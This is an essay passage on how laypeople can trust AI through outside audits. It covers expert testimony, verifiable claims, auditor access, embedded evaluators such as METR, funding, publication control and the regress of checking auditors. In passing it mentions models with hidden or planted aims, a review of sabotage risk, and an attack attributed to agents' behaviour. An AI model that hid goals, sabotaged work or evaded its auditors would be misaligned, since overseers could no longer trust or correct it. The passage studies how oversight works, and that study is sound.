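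In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about experts who aren't independent is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Repetition can carry some information if the specialists are careful about what they repeat. If a specialist would have refused to quote a sloppy card, her quoting this one gives the nurse some evidence that the card is accurate. But the calculation should count her among those who check a little, since she is more likely to repeat the claim if it is true.

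On Goldman's account, an expert can add real weight either by using evidence from outside the card, such as a separate experiment, or by checking the company's reasoning for objections the company missed. The nurse can often find out whether a specialist has done one of these things by asking where the figure came from.

### What outside checking adds

Both kinds of independent work are easier if companies make claims that outsiders can test. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, defined *verifiable claims* as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They noted that air passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe, not because of its publicity about safety.

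Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations. The first was to create a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. Some concerned institutions, such as paying people who find safety flaws and sharing reports of incidents. Others concerned software, such as keeping records that let investigators trace how an accident happened, or hardware, such as giving academics enough computing power to test companies' claims. They also warned that some important claims can't be verified at all. Claim (d), that nothing in the chatbot works toward another aim, still looks like one of them.

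How much an audit can establish depends partly on what the auditors can examine. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors with only black-box access will miss too much. With white-box access, they can attack the model more effectively, study its computations and retrain it to see what it can do. With documents, training data and the company's own test results, they can also study how the company built the model and choose better tests. The auditing experiments suggest that access to the internals doesn't always help much in practice, but they provide less evidence about the value of documents and staff.

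Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders often see a model too late. Companies have usually invited them to test the finished version shortly before release, but a company may use a model internally long before that, and the behaviour behind July's attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone can't reveal those risks. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants the job of embedded evaluator, but readers don't have to trust it to accept the point about timing.

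### Who pays, who gets access and who decides what to publish

Funding was still a problem six years after Brundage and colleagues proposed their task force. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" METR, though, is well funded for a nonprofit. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, for work that includes risk assessments and investigating incidents.

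The terms vary considerably across several recent arrangements. The table draws on METR's account of a model test (METR, 2026), NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* and, for the government test, FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

| Check | Who pays | What the outsiders can examine | Who controls publication |
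|---|---|---|---|
| British and American government institutes test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | The two governments | The model before release, under voluntary agreements | The American institute released the results |
| METR tests OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR, from money it raises | The finished model, a "railfree" version, its raw chain of thought and answers to written questions | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
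| METR investigates the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, August 2026 | METR, from money it raises | The agents' behaviour and reasoning | METR issued its own report, on the same day as OpenAI's |
| METR works inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR, under Anthropic's plan for nonprofits | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
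| SecureBio reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, 2026 | SecureBio, under the same plan | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic has to approve |
| Accenture's AI business, Faculty, evaluates Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Less than METR, at this early stage | Accenture has fewer rights than METR |

METR states at the top of its June post that OpenAI had to approve it, so a reader could reasonably give the post less weight. If OpenAI could have blocked an unwelcome finding, the absence of one is weak evidence. The August investigation gave the public a second account of an event that only OpenAI would otherwise have described. But the agents were OpenAI's, so METR depended on the company for much of the evidence. In Goldman's terms, the investigation was closer to a critical reading of the company's evidence than to a separate experiment.

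Readers may also be unable to check what an auditor with access has seen. In a 2025 pilot, METR saw unredacted evidence about a Claude model and asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions behind its judgement, but could not publish the answers. METR (2026) later reviewed a document about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It had read a revised version that was not yet public, and promised to update its review if the public version differed in ways that mattered. That is good practice, but until that version was published, readers had to trust METR's description of it. As Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns in its title, giving auditors access is only a first step.

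In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Reuters then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were better than that report suggested. Six employees of the evaluator METR have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and the company can't veto their findings. METR can also publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted words. A layperson can use such a dispute as evidence, because it shows that the company hid something its evaluator thought people should know.

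Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. Accenture may meet that standard, but it also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and the drug study suggests that their concern is justified.

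OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible partners but argues that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access Altman had promised. CNBC reports that OpenAI had earlier dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators who are free to interview staff may still learn little from them.

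### Rules for audits

Most of these arrangements exist because companies agreed to them. In the White House accord of September 2026, several large AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company can pick a friendly auditor, or stop cooperating with a strict one, without breaking any law.

Some state legislators want to leave companies less choice. Illinois's SB 315 covers outside audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 covers the auditors. As introduced in 2025, the California bill would make auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct to that agency. A public register would give a hospital manager somewhere to look for complaints, which are part of an auditor's track record and which she can understand without technical knowledge.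 But it wouldn't show her which auditors are good. For any audit law, she would also want to know who chooses the auditor and whether the public sees the result.

### Trust in institutions

The hospital's patient has never heard of the chatbot and is unlikely to look anything up. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, think this is normal for the public, who are mostly subject to AI rather than users of it. People encounter too many systems, often without noticing, to form a view of each. They can only trust or distrust the system of rules and enforcement around the companies, which Knowles and Richards call AI as an institution.

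Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they argue that such a system needs a shared language for what counts as trustworthy, norms with visible penalties for breaking them, and people with the power to enforce them. Documentation should therefore give expert auditors the facts they need to reach a decision, and past decisions should serve as precedents, much as in case law. When authorities withdraw a harmful system, they should announce it so that the public can see that the rules work.

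Knowles and Richards even say that explaining a system's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that people have to understand AI to be safe from it. They don't want less scrutiny, and they welcome lawsuits as a way to develop norms. They think people need to know that someone with the right skills has examined the decisions behind a system and has the authority to act on the findings. Lazar's argument for public explanation is compatible with much of this, because it concerns rules and who authorised them more than computations.

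Their argument is theoretical and doesn't test what makes people trust AI. It fits the patient's situation well, but if visible enforcement produces trust, a watchdog that looks busy while missing most faults could produce it too. The present arrangements are also incomplete by their standard, because permission to publish a finding doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop a release.

### Who checks the auditors

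If the patient relies on auditors, somebody has to check whether the auditors are any good, and somebody else has to check the checker. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) describes how the institutions that societies build to manage opaque processes become opaque themselves, and so need more specialists and more audits. METR is a small example. It holds companies' secrets, which makes it a target, and it reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but outsiders mostly have to take its word for that.

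The checking can stop after a few rounds if each one is independent. Suppose an auditor has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault. If a second, equally good auditor works independently, the chance that both miss it is 9%, and with a third it is 2.7%. Before long, another audit costs more than it is worth. But if the second auditor only reads the first one's report, or uses tools that miss the same faults, the chance that both miss it stays close to 30%.

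Rival auditors also help much less if the company chooses among them. Suppose three out of ten auditors would miss the fault. An auditor chosen at random would miss it 30% of the time, but a company that knew which three would miss it could always hire one of them. According to NDTV, experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide who reviews them. A regulator could assign the auditors instead, or several hospitals could hire one together.

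A test that others can repeat is better still, because a rival can expose a mistake without anyone's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's evaluations and marks most of them as partnerships with the developer. It marks one as having no company involvement, an evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Those developers publish weights that anyone can download, so another group could run the same tests. Outsiders can repeat tests of a closed model only if the company gives them enough access and still offers that version. For claim (c), that the chatbot rarely omits an allergy, the hospital can end the regress itself by comparing summaries with records, which takes no expertise in AI.

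Liability doesn't supply another check. As with developers, it can make auditors more careful but also more guarded in what they say. A court can demand records that nobody else may see, but someone has to discover the mistake before they can sue. An auditor who wrongly clears a chatbot of having another aim might never be sued, since the only sign could be a few summaries that are slightly too smooth. For claim (d), people without expertise therefore have to judge an auditor by its record of finding planted aims.

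Schliesser draws a more practical lesson from aircraft accidents. Investigators use flight recorders and reassembled wreckage to work backwards to a cause, and language models have no equivalent of the recorder. But when investigators can't establish whether some factor caused a crash, they may still recommend guarding against it because they can't rule it out. The hospital could take the same precaution with its chatbot by having ordinary software copy the allergy field from the patient's record to the top of every summary. A nurse would then see the penicillin allergy whether or not the chatbot mentioned it, provided somebody had entered it in the record.
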